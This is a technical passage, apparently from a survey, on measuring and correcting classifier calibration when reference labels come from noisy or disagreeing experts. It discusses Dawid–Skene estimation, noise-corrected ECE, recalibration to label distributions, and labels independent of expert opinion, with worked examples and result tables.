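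1. Start with the majority vote as a provisional truth. A agrees with it on 174 of 200 cases, so her accuracy is 87%. B and C each agree with it on 158, or 79%.
2. Use these accuracies to work out how probable each label is. Take a case where A disagrees with both of the others. If A is right, then she was right and two people were wrong, which has probability 0.87 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.038. If B and C are right, the probability is 0.13 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.081. The chance that A is right is therefore 0.038 / (0.038 + 0.081), or 32%.
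3. Recalculate the accuracies, counting each case in proportion to these probabilities. A now gets credit for 32% of each of the 26 cases on which she stood alone, where the majority vote gave her none. She also gets slightly less than full credit for the other cases, because the majority may be wrong there too. Her new accuracy is 85%, and B's and C's is 74%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

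| Round | A's accuracy | B's and C's accuracy | Chance that A is right when she stands alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 79% | 32% |
| 2 | 85% | 74% | 41% |
| 3 | 85% | 73% | 45% |
| 7 | 87% | 71% | 51% |
| Final | 90% | 70% | 62% |

B and C disagree on 84 cases, and A sides with each of them equally often. One would expect this pattern from one good reader and two mediocre ones. By the seventh round, A's answer has become more probable than the majority's on the 26 cases where she disagrees with both B and C, so the final label for those cases is the opposite of the majority vote. The example shows why Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure".

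In general each annotator has two rates. Let a be the share of true negatives that the annotator calls positive, and b the share of true positives that they call positive. If μ is the overall share of positives, step 2 gives each case the probability

γ = μL₁ / (μL₁ + (1 − μ)L₀).

L₁ is the probability of the observed answers if the case is positive. It is the product of a factor b for each annotator who said "yes" and a factor 1 − b for each who said "no". L₀ is the same product with a in place of b. In step 3, the new μ is the average of γ over all cases. The new b is the share of "yes" answers when each case is weighted by γ, and the new a is the same share with weights 1 − γ.

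The loop needs at least three annotators. With two, the frequencies of the four possible pairs of answers give three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: μ and two rates for each annotator. With three annotators there are seven numbers and seven unknowns, which is just enough to estimate the unknowns but leaves none to check whether the model is right. The loop also requires the assumption that at least one annotator says "yes" more often to positives than to negatives, because otherwise the model fits the answers equally well with every label reversed.

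Besides the labels, the model gives an estimate of each expert's accuracy, which a deferral system needs, without a separate reference.

### Correcting the calibration error

Even good labels contain some errors, which distort a calibration test in a predictable way. Hanada and Futami use the annotators' error rates to remove the distortion.

Suppose an annotator with a = 0.10 and b = 0.80 labels a bin in which 60% of the cases are truly positive. The annotator says "yes" to 80% of the positive cases and 10% of the negative cases, so the overall share of "yes" labels is 0.48 + 0.04 = 0.52. A classifier that outputs 0.60 for every case in the bin is perfectly calibrated there, but its outputs appear 8 percentage points too high when scored against this annotator.

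Adding more cases does not help, because the share of "yes" answers settles at 52%. A majority vote helps only partly. Three independent annotators with these rates would reach a "yes" majority on 2.8% of negatives and 89.6% of positives. That amounts to 54.9% of the bin, still 5 points below the true share of positives.

The relation between the true rate m and the share of "yes" answers is a straight line, so it can be inverted:

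share of "yes" = a + (b − a)m, and therefore m = (share of "yes" − a) / (b − a).

With the numbers above, (0.52 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.60, which recovers the true rate. The noise-corrected ECE applies this correction to every bin, then takes the usual weighted average of the gaps between the corrected rate and the classifier's average output.

Each answer can also be corrected separately. A "yes" from this annotator becomes (1 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 1.29 and a "no" becomes (0 − 0.10) / 0.70 = −0.14. Neither value is a possible probability, but 52 cases at 1.29 and 48 at −0.14 average to the correct 0.60. With several annotators, Hanada and Futami average the corrected answers for each case and can give more weight to annotators whose corrected answers vary less.

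The correction increases sampling error because it divides by b − a. In a bin of 100 cases, a 52% share of "yes" answers has a standard error of 5 points, and dividing by 0.70 raises it to 7. An annotator with a = 0.40 and b = 0.60 would also say "yes" to 52% of this bin, but the corrected rate would have a standard error of 25 points and be practically useless.

The error rates usually have to be estimated from the annotators' answers. With three or more annotators, Hanada and Futami can use the Dawid–Skene model. With two, they also use the classifier's scores to split the cases into a high and a low group. If the share of positives differs between the groups but the annotators' error rates are the same in both, the six observable quantities are enough to estimate the six unknowns.

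### Results on toy and tabular data

Hanada and Futami first tested the corrected ECE on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They kept one classifier fixed and varied the true frequencies, so that it was calibrated in one condition and miscalibrated in two others. Three simulated annotators had false-positive rates of 8%, 13% and 18%, and missed 16%, 11% and 6% of positives, respectively. The table gives errors in percentage points, averaged over 200 repetitions of 8,000 cases each.

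| Condition | True ECE | Error when half the cases estimate the annotators' rates and half the ECE | Error when all cases do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0 | 1.96 | 1.34 |
| Shifted | 8.96 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Nonlinear | 8.33 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

For the miscalibrated conditions, the estimates were within about half a point of the truth when all cases were used for both purposes. The error is largest for the calibrated classifier because ECE adds up absolute gaps, so chance fluctuations can only push it above zero. Estimated error rates worked almost as well as the true ones. But plain majority vote came close to the corrected version in the shifted condition, and Hanada and Futami note that the correction is not necessarily more accurate in a finite sample. If annotators are good and labels are few, the correction can add as much error through variance as it removes by reducing bias.

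The correction made much more difference in the second experiment, which concerned recalibration. Hanada and Futami trained six kinds of classifier on four public datasets about income, credit default, mortgages and medical spending. For the recalibration step, they replaced the original labels with answers from two to four simulated annotators, who flipped labels at rates between 2% and 30%. They then computed the ECE against the original labels of separate test cases.

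They recalibrated in several ways, including temperature scaling and binning, which replaces every output in a bin with the average label in that bin. The uncorrected versions used the average of the annotators' raw answers as the target, and the corrected versions used the corrected answers. The figures are ECE × 100, averaged over the classifiers and annotator settings.

| Dataset | Before recalibration | Temperature scaling, uncorrected | Temperature scaling, corrected | Binning, uncorrected | Binning, corrected |
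|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.58 | 12.22 | 3.00 | 9.17 | 0.80 |
| CreditDefault | 8.43 | 12.50 | 5.54 | 9.06 | 1.51 |
| HMDA | 6.44 | 15.33 | 4.44 | 11.39 | 0.79 |
| MEPS | 10.65 | 19.12 | 12.09 | 10.56 | 2.39 |

Uncorrected temperature scaling made calibration worse on all four datasets and nearly doubled the ECE on ACSIncome. Because of the straight-line relation, the annotator in the earlier example says "yes" to between 10% and 80% of the items in any bin, however extreme the true rate is. Fitting a classifier to these answers therefore pulls its probabilities towards the middle. Calibration would still appear to improve if it were measured against the same annotators' answers.

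Corrected binning reduced the ECE to between 0.8 and 2.4 points. Corrected temperature scaling lowered it on three datasets but raised it slightly on MEPS. The temperature with the best log score doesn't always give a lower ECE. But binning reduces the classifier's output to a handful of values, so the classifier may lose some of its ability to tell cases apart.

These results show that the correction works when its assumptions hold. They are weaker evidence that it works with real experts, because Hanada and Futami generated the annotators' errors in exactly the way the method assumes.

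### When the assumptions fail

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing (2021)* lists the assumptions of the Dawid–Skene model: each annotator behaves the same way throughout, an answer depends on the case only through its true label, and annotators err independently given the true label. The corrected ECE needs a version of the second assumption. Among cases with the same true label, an annotator must be equally likely to say "yes" whether the classifier's score is high or low.

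Medical images probably violate the assumption that a reader's error rates depend only on the true label quite often. Suppose a reader says "yes" to 95% of obvious pneumonias, 65% of subtle ones and 10% of healthy lungs. If half of all pneumonias are subtle, her average rate on positives is 80%, and the correction applies that figure to every bin. In a high-scoring bin with a true pneumonia rate of 90%, where all the pneumonias are obvious, she says "yes" to 86.5% of cases and the corrected rate is 109%, which is impossible. In a low-scoring bin with a true rate of 30%, where they are all subtle, the corrected rate is 24%. A perfectly calibrated classifier would appear miscalibrated in both bins.

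The retinopathy grades show a similar pattern. The specialists' majority vote missed 25 of the 144 moderate cases, or 17%, but none of the 66 severe or proliferative ones. A classifier for moderate or worse disease would presumably score the severe cases higher, so the vote's error rate would fall as the score rises.

One way to relax the assumption is to give each case its own difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD that does this. In GLAD, an annotator with ability α labels a case correctly with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)), where a larger β means an easier case. An annotator with α = 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1 but only 55% when β is 0.1. GLAD can therefore represent cases so hard that everybody is nearly guessing.

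The Dawid–Skene method cannot correct errors that all the experts share, because it cannot distinguish a unanimous wrong answer from a unanimous right one. Suppose three readers all miss the same 20% of pneumonias because the signs are too faint, and make no other mistakes. They never disagree, so the method estimates their error rate as zero. Among cases to which a calibrated classifier assigns a 60% probability of pneumonia, the readers label only 48% positive. The method leaves that figure unchanged, so the classifier's predictions appear to be 12 points too high. Adding readers who miss the same cases would only make the wrong figure look better supported.

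Shared errors do less harm if the error rates come from a separate source. Hanada and Futami point out that independence is needed to estimate unknown error rates, but not to apply the correction. If biopsies on a representative sample had shown that each reader finds 80% of pneumonias and raises no false alarms, the correction would give 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60, which is right even though the three readers' errors are identical. A modest number of independently verified cases may therefore be more useful than a large number of extra opinions.

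The independence assumption also makes the model overconfident when there are many annotators. If 30 people who are each right 70% of the time split 18 to 12 on a case, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the model gives the majority's answer a probability of 99.4%. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) tested the model on two sets of safety ratings in which people disagree for legitimate reasons. The model gave the favoured label a probability above 0.99 for 92% of the items in one set and 98% in the other, and it rated people in the minority as incompetent. Such labels would be a bad reference for calibration because they would penalise a classifier for uncertain predictions on items that divide people.

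Hanada and Futami acknowledge most of these limits. They call their assumptions strong and say that their one test on real human labels, from crowd workers sorting photographs, does not verify them. They warn that the correction becomes unstable when a and b are close, and that the loop may stop before it reaches the best solution. The method so far handles only yes/no labels and expects the same number of answers for every case, which many expert datasets do not provide. It also assumes that each case has one meaningful true answer, so it treats a dissenting expert as mistaken rather than as offering another valid reading.

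## The view that the spread of expert opinion is the target

A pancreatic tumour often has no sharp edge on a CT scan, so five specialists who outline it will draw five different borders, perhaps without any of them making a mistake. Kirscher, Ertl and colleagues (2026) argue in *TwinTrack* that such disagreement comes partly from ambiguity in the image, not just from noise in the labels. On this view, the reference for a contested case should be the distribution of the experts' labels, and a classifier should output the share of experts who chose each label.

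If 60% of competent experts would choose one label and 40% another, and no further evidence is available, a prediction of 60/40 gives the user all there is to know. A single label would hide how likely a second expert is to disagree, which a doctor would want to know when deciding whether to ask for a second opinion. Two experts chosen at random disagree 48% of the time when opinion is split 60/40, but less than 10% of the time when it is split 95/5.

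### The argument against majority-vote labels

Suppose that 60% of experts choose A and 40% choose B on every case in a test set. One classifier outputs 0.6 for A each time, which matches the experts exactly. Scored against the majority vote, which is always A, its top class is always right but its confidence is only 0.6, so its ECE is 0.40. Another classifier outputs 1.0 for A each time and has an ECE of zero, even though 40% of experts choose B.

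| Score (lower is better) | Outputs 0.6 for A | Outputs 1.0 for A |
|---|---|---|
| ECE against majority-vote labels | 0.40 | 0 |
| Brier score against majority-vote labels | 0.16 | 0 |
| ECE against the answer of a randomly chosen expert | 0 | 0.40 |
| Brier score against the answer of a randomly chosen expert | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The ranking reverses only if the analyst changes the label. Switching to a proper score does not reverse it, because the prediction with the best expected score is the true probability of whatever label the analyst supplies.

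Baan, Aziz and colleagues make this argument for language tasks in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022). They require that any classifier whose output equals the human label distribution count as perfectly calibrated, and show that ECE against the majority label violates this requirement. The ECE of 0.40 is correct if the output is read as a forecast of the majority vote, since 0.6 is then far too low. But few users want that forecast, and a doctor who reads "100%" will probably not guess that two in five specialists would disagree.

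### Three measures that compare a classifier with its annotators

Baan and colleagues propose three measures in place of ECE. Let f_c(x) be the classifier's probability for class c on case x, and let π_c(x) be the share of annotators who chose class c for that case. The entropy of a distribution p is H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c, which is zero when all the probability is on one class and largest when the classes are equally likely.

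- The entropy error, EntCE(x) = H(f(x)) − H(π(x)), compares how undecided the classifier and the annotators are.
- The ranking score, RankCS, is the share of cases on which the classifier puts all the classes in the same order as the annotators do.
- The distribution error, DistCE(x) = ½ Σ_c |f_c(x) − π_c(x)|, is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

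Take a case on which annotators split 60/30/10 over three classes. The table shows three possible outputs, with entropy in natural logarithms.

| Classifier's output | EntCE | Same ranking as annotators | DistCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/30/10 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| 60/10/30 | 0 | No | 0.20 |
| 80/15/5 | −0.29 | Yes | 0.20 |

The second output has the right amount of uncertainty but assigns it to the wrong classes, while the third is too confident. DistCE is the strictest of the three measures, but it doesn't distinguish these two errors, which is a reason to report the others as well. EntCE and DistCE give a value for each case without binning, so an analyst can look at the worst cases as well as the average.

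### The results on ChaosNLI

Baan and colleagues tested the measures on ChaosNLI, a 2020 dataset for natural language inference, a task in which people decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The dataset's creators picked items on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed, then collected 100 new labels for each. ChaosNLI has 4,645 items from three older datasets, and Baan and colleagues used only those from SNLI.

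One study compared a RoBERTa language model trained on SNLI with a temperature-scaled version and with an "oracle" that outputs each class's observed share of the 100 labels.

| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE against the majority label | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| RankCS (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
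| Average size of EntCE | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Average DistCE | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The oracle has the worst ECE of the three, at 0.25. Its top class is always the majority label, so it is always scored as correct, but its confidence averages only 75% because that is the average share of annotators who chose that label. The oracle scores perfectly on the other measures by construction, since the same votes supply both its outputs and the reference.

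Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 but the average DistCE only from 0.26 to 0.22. After scaling, fewer items had very large errors, but fewer also had errors near zero. The scaled probabilities still differed from the annotators' shares by 22 percentage points on average, even though an ECE of 0.03 would usually be taken as a sign that they could be trusted.

To estimate how low DistCE could realistically go, Baan and colleagues built two stand-ins for a very good classifier, each of which output the shares among 20 randomly drawn votes. The stand-ins' error distributions were almost identical, with a divergence of 0.004. The divergence from one of them to RoBERTa was 0.688, and temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.611. The comparison slightly favours the stand-ins because their 20 votes were among the 100 used to score them, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

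ChaosNLI is a demanding test because its creators selected contested items. Where annotators nearly always agree, the majority label and the label distribution are almost the same, so the choice between them matters little.

### Why temperature scaling picks too low a temperature

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, explain why recalibration on majority labels leaves this gap. Suppose annotators split 70/30 on a group of cases, and a two-class network gives the majority class a probability of 0.85. Every majority label in the group is the same, so the log score against these labels keeps improving as the probability rises towards 1, which favours a lower temperature. Against the label distribution, the best probability is 0.70, which requires a temperature of about 2. Temperature scaling fits a single temperature to the whole dataset,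 so the result is a compromise between these cases and others where the network is confidently wrong, and using majority labels makes that temperature too low.

CIFAR-10H is a set of everyday photographs with about 50 labels each. For a ResNet-50 image network on this set, the fitted temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with the label distributions. If the raw scores of the top two classes differ by 6 and the other classes are negligible, the top class has a probability of 99.8% before scaling, 95% at a temperature of 2.03, and 87% at 3.18.

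Tao and colleagues also argue that the error grows as annotators disagree more, provided the classifier's confidence stays about the same. They found this pattern in all three dataset-network combinations they plotted and in an artificial dataset they built with one ambiguous cluster. Their proofs make simplifying assumptions and cover individual cases, not the ECE of a whole dataset. Stutz and colleagues had earlier found a similar problem in dermatology, with sets of possible diagnoses calibrated to voted labels.

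Unlike Baan and colleagues, Tao and colleagues keep ECE but change the reference labels. They draw one label per case at random from the annotators' distribution, compute ECE, and average over 100 draws. They call this "true-label" ECE, although the labels are only annotators' opinions.

### Recalibrating to the label distribution

The simplest of their methods keeps temperature scaling and replaces the majority label with the full distribution. If zᵢ is the vector of raw scores for case i, and softmax is the function that turns raw scores into probabilities, the method picks the T that minimises

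L(T) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σ_c π_c(xᵢ) log softmax(zᵢ / T)_c.

A variant uses one randomly chosen annotation per case instead of the full distribution. One label is a poor guide to a 60/40 split on a single case, but the method estimates only one number, the temperature, and across thousands of cases minority answers appear about as often as they should. On CIFAR-10H, the fitted temperature averaged 3.17 with one label per case and was 3.18 with the full distributions.

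Dirichlet calibration is more flexible. It multiplies the raw scores by a fitted matrix and adds a constant for each class, so it has 110 parameters with ten classes. The last method is for datasets that have only majority labels. It measures the average probability the network assigns to classes other than the majority label, spreads that amount evenly over all the classes to make an artificial distribution, and then fits a temperature to that distribution.

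The table gives the ECE, in per cent, against labels drawn from the annotators' distributions, for one of the two networks tested on each dataset.

| Dataset and network | Before recalibration | Temperature, majority labels | Temperature, label distributions | Temperature, one random label per case | Dirichlet, label distributions | Temperature, artificial distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
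| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.97 | 4.29 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 1.25 | 1.57 |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.79 | 10.55 | 3.22 | 2.82 | 2.57 | 4.16 |
| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B4 | 25.87 | 18.72 | 9.76 | 10.09 | 8.35 | 9.34 |
| DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 | 34.56 | 22.25 | 5.13 | 5.07 | 3.94 | 5.05 |

Changing the target helped much more than making the method more flexible. Dirichlet calibration fitted to majority labels had a higher ECE than plain temperature scaling in all four settings. The artificial distributions did surprisingly well given that they contain no information about the annotators, but they depend on the network's average uncertainty being close to the annotators' average disagreement. For a second network on ISIC 2019, they produced too high a temperature (3.98, compared with 2.68 from the label distributions), and the ECE fell only from 17.04% to 15.49%.

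The label distributions for the skin-image collections ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST are synthetic. For ISIC 2019, Tao and colleagues simulated nine annotators per image from a table of how often dermatologists confuse each pair of conditions, with an average agreement of 75%. The chance of confusion depends only on the image's consensus diagnosis, so each simulated annotator has a 73% chance of labelling a melanoma "melanoma", whether it is a textbook case or barely visible. The skin results therefore show that the methods can recover a level of disagreement that the researchers put in, but not that they work on disagreements among real dermatologists. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this and name VinDr-CXR and CheXpert as better tests, because several radiologists labelled the same images.

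The evidence from real annotators therefore comes from photographs and sentences, and crowd workers, not specialists, labelled both.

### Scoring predictions against experts' votes

Some medical benchmarks already score systems against several experts. The largest, a 2024 contest on the machine learning competition platform Kaggle, drew 3,507 competitors in 2,767 teams, according to Albumentations' *AI competitions*. Experts reviewed 50-second samples of EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) from critically ill patients and voted on which pattern each sample showed. *Classifying Harmful Brain Activity*, a page by one of the teams, notes that the experts often split evenly between a seizure and another pattern.

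Entrants had to predict the share of votes for each of six patterns. Pillay, Moore and colleagues (2024), who built a system for the contest, give the metric as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is

KL = Σ_c π_c log(π_c / f_c)

for each sample. It is zero when the predicted shares equal the votes, and it grows without limit as the predicted share approaches zero for a pattern that some experts chose.

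According to the contest tracker clist.by, the fourth-placed team scored 0.28 and the entry in 1,023rd place scored 0.41. On a sample where the experts are unanimous, a score of 0.28 corresponds to giving their answer a probability of 76%, and 0.41 to 66%.

Even a model that perfectly predicted the spread of expert opinion would have an expected score above 0, because the votes are only a small sample of that opinion. Suppose that all qualified experts would split 60/40 but only three vote. A model that outputs exactly 0.6 and 0.4 has an expected score of about 0.21, since three votes can never divide 60/40. With 20 votes, its expected score would be about 0.03. How good a score of 0.28 is therefore depends on how many experts voted on the test samples. Contestants took account of this in training. *HMS Competition*, the code page of the 15th-placed team, describes giving more weight to samples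 with more votes.

### Scoring predictions against several outlines

The CURVAS challenge applies the same idea to segmentation, in which a program marks every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) that belongs to an organ or tumour. Riera-Marín and colleagues (2025) report the results from seven teams in *Calibration and Uncertainty for multiRater Volume Assessment in multiorgan Segmentation (CURVAS) challenge*. They treat segmentation as inherently subjective and use several annotators' outlines as the reference. According to *Latent-to-Latent Flow for Volumetric Stochastic Segmentation* (2026), the dataset has 90 CT scans, with outlines of the pancreas, kidney and liver from three raters. *A MultiRater MultiOrgan Abdominal CT Dataset for Calibration Analysis and Uncertainty Modeling* describes the clinical worry behind the challenge, that overconfident programs could lead radiologists to over-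 or underestimate the risk of malignancy.

A second edition in 2025, called CURVAS-PDACVI, concerned pancreatic tumours and had five expert outlines per scan. It provided 40 scans for training and 64 for testing, and used four kinds of score:

- overlap between the predicted and expert regions, averaged over several probability thresholds;
- ECE, computed against each expert separately and then averaged;
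- the error in the predicted distribution of tumour volumes, compared with the volumes the experts outlined;
- the error in the predicted extent to which the tumour had invaded each of five blood vessels.

Kirscher and colleagues won with a system that calibrates each voxel's probability to the share of experts who marked it as tumour. They trained networks on a separate dataset and used the 40 scans only to fit a rising curve that maps the networks' outputs to those shares. To test the choice of target, they also fitted the curve in other ways, changing nothing else.

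| Target of recalibration | Overlap (higher is better) | ECE (lower is better) | Volume error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.553 | 0.0156 | 6,032 |
| One expert's outline | 0.300 | 0.0209 | 10,342 |
| Each expert's outline, with the results averaged | 0.307 | 0.0209 | 9,860 |
| Share of experts | 0.569 | 0.0147 | 5,924 |

The share of experts was the best target on all three scores, but its advantage over no recalibration was modest and, for volume, not statistically significant. The choice of target alone does not easily explain its large advantage over the per-expert curves. In any bin, the average of the five experts' rates is by definition the share of experts, so averaging five curves should give nearly the same result as fitting one curve to the shares. Some other difference in how the curves were fitted probably contributed.

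The ECE figures are tiny because most voxels are obvious background, which every method handles well. Kirscher and colleagues report that their reliability diagram improved clearly while the ECE barely changed. Averaging the ECE over individual experts also fits poorly with the view behind the challenge. If a model outputs 0.6 for a bin of voxels and the five experts marked 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of them, the model matches the average share exactly but has an average error of 0.12. A reliability diagram that compares the model's outputs with the share of experts who marked each voxel avoids this problem.

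### Recalibration compared with retraining

A model can learn the label distribution during training, or an analyst can adjust it afterwards. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step contributes, using 9,553 Instagram comments that five crowd workers had rated for the severity of cyberbullying. All five workers chose the same level for only 4.1% of the comments.

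The starting model was trained on majority labels and then improved in steps. The Brier score here measures the squared distance between the predicted and actual shares of workers choosing each label.

| Step | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model trained on majority labels | 0.294 |
| Temperature scaling on majority labels | 0.182 |
| More flexible recalibration on majority labels | 0.164 |
| The same recalibration on label distributions | 0.144 |
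| Training on label distributions, then recalibration | 0.137 |
| Estimated score of a model that knew the true shares | 0.069 |

The last row is above zero because five workers are only a sample. Temperature scaling achieved half of the possible improvement without using any label distributions, by making an overconfident model less confident. Recalibrating to the distributions brought the total to 67%, and retraining added only three percentage points. Accuracy hardly changed, so a benchmark that reported only accuracy would have shown almost none of the improvement.

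Temperature scaling also helped on two other datasets, one about irony and one about abuse directed at chatbots, where it achieved 63% and 27% of the possible improvement. Recalibrating to the label distributions added nothing further, while retraining again added a little. An analyst with an existing model should therefore recalibrate first, but whether the label distributions are worth using for that step seems to vary by task.

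### Abstaining on contested cases

If annotators disagree on a case, a classifier could abstain and leave it to a person. Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*. A base model trained on majority labels outputs its probabilities, and a second model estimates how a crowd of annotators would split on the same item. The system abstains if the distance between the two distributions exceeds a threshold.

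Distance alone fails when both models output 50/50, because the distance is then zero and the system answers. Khurana and colleagues therefore also tried adding the base model's entropy to the distance, so that the system also abstains when the base model is undecided.

On 312 test items from ChaosNLI, the system answered more items at the same accuracy than the usual method, which abstains when the top probability is low. It answered 76% of items instead of 62% at 80% accuracy, and 36% instead of 8% at 90% accuracy. In this test, the second model had been trained on items with 100 labels each.

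Hate speech datasets had at most five labels per item, too few to learn the distribution directly, so Khurana and colleagues trained a separate model for each annotator who had labelled more than 2,000 items and combined the models' predictions. On test items from the same datasets as the training data, this method did no better than using the top probability. It did better on three hate speech datasets not used in training, but those results are for the group of annotators that worked best on each dataset. They probably overstate what a user would get without knowing in advance which group to choose.

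Bisharat and colleagues found little benefit from knowing where people disagree. With 30% of comments sent to moderators, ranking by the model's confidence gave 77.0% accuracy on the rest. Adding the actual disagreement among the five workers raised accuracy only to 77.2%, a difference within sampling error. The model's uncertainty was also little better than chance at identifying contested comments, with an AUC of 0.54 against 0.50 for chance.

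Disagreement among annotators seems useful for abstention when there are many labels to learn it from, but perhaps not otherwise. Its role in deferral is also limited, because deferral depends on whether a particular expert is more likely than the classifier to be right.

### With few labels, the distribution is uncertain

Most expert datasets have between one and five labels per case, which is too few to measure a 60/40 split. Baan and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend collecting many labels for at least a small test set. Having too few labels also affects their strictest measure, DistCE, which they describe as a proper scoring rule. It is one only when the analyst knows the actual distribution. With a single vote per case from a population split 60/40, a classifier that outputs 0.6 has an expected DistCE of 0.48, while one that outputs 1.0 has 0.40. Lower scores are better, so DistCE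 then favours the overconfident classifier, even though it was designed to expose overconfidence.

The Brier score doesn't have this flaw. In the same situation it gives 0.24 to the first classifier and 0.40 to the second, so it ranks them correctly even with one vote per case. Having many cases can also make up for having few labels per case in fitting. Tao and colleagues needed only one label per case, and Bisharat and colleagues obtained the same Brier score of 0.146 whether they fitted their recalibration to one label per comment or to all five. This only works if the labels come from experts picked at random, because if one radiologist labels every case, the classifier becomes calibrated to her opinions.

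A few labels per case can't support a claim about any single case. Suppose a classifier gives label A a probability of 0.6 on every case, but 90% of experts choose A on half of the cases and 30% choose it on the other half. The average share is 60%, so the classifier's ECE against randomly chosen experts is zero, although it is 30 points off on each case. With one label per case, an analyst could tell from the Brier score that another classifier was better, but not how far off either was on a particular case.

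### One distribution can hide stable differences

Experts can split 60/40 because each is unsure and would choose A about 60% of the time on similar cases, or because 60% follow one convention and 40% another, with no doubt on either side. The retina specialists who disagreed about how wide a zone to consider were an example of the second kind of split. The label distribution is the same either way, but a patient who already has a doctor would want to know what that doctor's convention implies.

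Bisharat and colleagues examined this with the irony dataset, which records whether each annotator was a man or a woman. The two groups called nearly the same share of items ironic (32% and 30%), but their majority labels differed on 26% of items, and a single output for an item cannot match both groups when they answer it differently. Training on the pooled distribution improved the Brier score for both groups compared with a recalibrated majority-label model, but the gap between them did not change, and the model still fitted women's answers worse by about 0.04.

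The usual reply is to model each annotator who has labelled enough cases, as Khurana and colleagues did, and then combine the models. The pooled distribution is a reasonable forecast of the answer when a case will go to whichever expert is on duty, but a deferral system that can choose between named experts needs a separate prediction for each one.

Pooling also requires deciding whose opinions to count. In Collab-CXR, the participating radiologists classified far more patients' X-rays as abnormal than the specialist panel did, so a classifier calibrated to one group would be badly calibrated to the other.

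### Experts can agree and be wrong

A label distribution, like the Dawid–Skene model, cannot reveal an error that all the experts share, so a classifier that repeats the error gets a perfect score.

For some tasks, supporters of this view have a good answer to the objection that a unanimous group can be wrong. The severity of an insult depends on how people judge it, so there may be nothing for the group to be wrong about, although Bisharat and colleagues point out that the target of an insult may judge it differently from a paid annotator. The border of a tumour is a harder case. Surgery may reveal where the tumour ended, but a doctor has to plan treatment from a scan that doesn't show exactly where it ends.

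The case for treating the spread of expert opinion as the target is much weaker when a later test can confirm the diagnosis. Tao and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a radiologist who may relax the follow-up after seeing 90% confidence that a lesion is malignant. After recalibration to a label distribution, a 90% confidence would be the share of experts who would call the lesion malignant, not the chance that it is cancer. If 60% of dermatologists would call a certain kind of mole a melanoma, biopsies might find cancer in 20% of such moles or in 95%, and collecting more opinions would not show which.

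## The view that the reference must be independent of expert opinion

Doctors who learned from the same teachers and textbooks can all be wrong about the same case. Suppose a hospital's radiologists agree on every X-ray but are wrong on one in ten, and a classifier is right every time. If the radiologists' answers are used as the labels, the radiologists score 100% and the classifier scores 90%. A deferral system built on these labels would send every X-ray to a radiologist and get one in ten wrong, although the classifier alone would get none wrong.

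On this view, showing that a confident classifier is right requires evidence from outside the group of experts, such as a biopsy, the patient's later health, a confirmed fraud or a checked proof. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues argue in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) that learning to defer requires labels independent of the humans in the system, and that such labels are often unavailable.

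### Labels from biopsies, outcomes and proofs

HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 skin-lesion images, has labels that are partly independent of expert opinion. For more than half of the images, pathologists examined tissue from the lesion under a microscope. Many ordinary moles were labelled benign because they did not change over three follow-up visits or a year and a half. The remaining labels come from a microscope that images living skin, or from expert consensus. The dataset records the evidence for each label, so an analyst can leave out the labels that rest on consensus alone.

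In payment fraud, the label can come from what happens after the purchase. If a merchant accepts a payment and the cardholder later disputes it, an investigation can establish whether the payment was fraudulent. An analyst who reviewed the purchase gave her answer before anyone knew the outcome, so her answer and the reference label come from different sources.

Mathematics is the clearest case, because anyone with the skill can repeat a calculation. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an exam question that asked for the dimension of a space as a formula in n. The official answer looked plausible, but counting directly for small values of n gave different numbers. Establishing the correct formula, n(n + 1)/2, did not require agreement among mathematicians.

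### When the tested expert helped set the reference

A reference label can also lack independence more directly, if the expert in a deferral test helped set it. Suppose three readers and a classifier are each right on 80% of yes/no cases, independently of one another, and the reference is the readers' majority vote.

A reader disagrees with the majority only if both of the other readers give the opposite answer. Either she is right and they are both wrong, or she is wrong and they are both right:

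0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16.

She therefore appears to be right on 84% of cases. The majority itself is right on 89.6%. The classifier agrees with it when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 0.738.

The classifier appears to be right on 73.8% of cases, about 10 points below a reader who is no more accurate. The reader's score is 4 points too high because her own vote counts towards the majority, and the classifier's is 6 points too low because the majority is sometimes wrong.

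On these labels, deferring every case would appear to raise accuracy from 73.8% to 84%, although the true gain is zero. A system trained on the labels would learn the same bias and defer too often. To match the reader's score, the classifier would have to be right on 93% of cases. With five readers, the gap between the reader's score and the classifier's shrinks to about 5 points.

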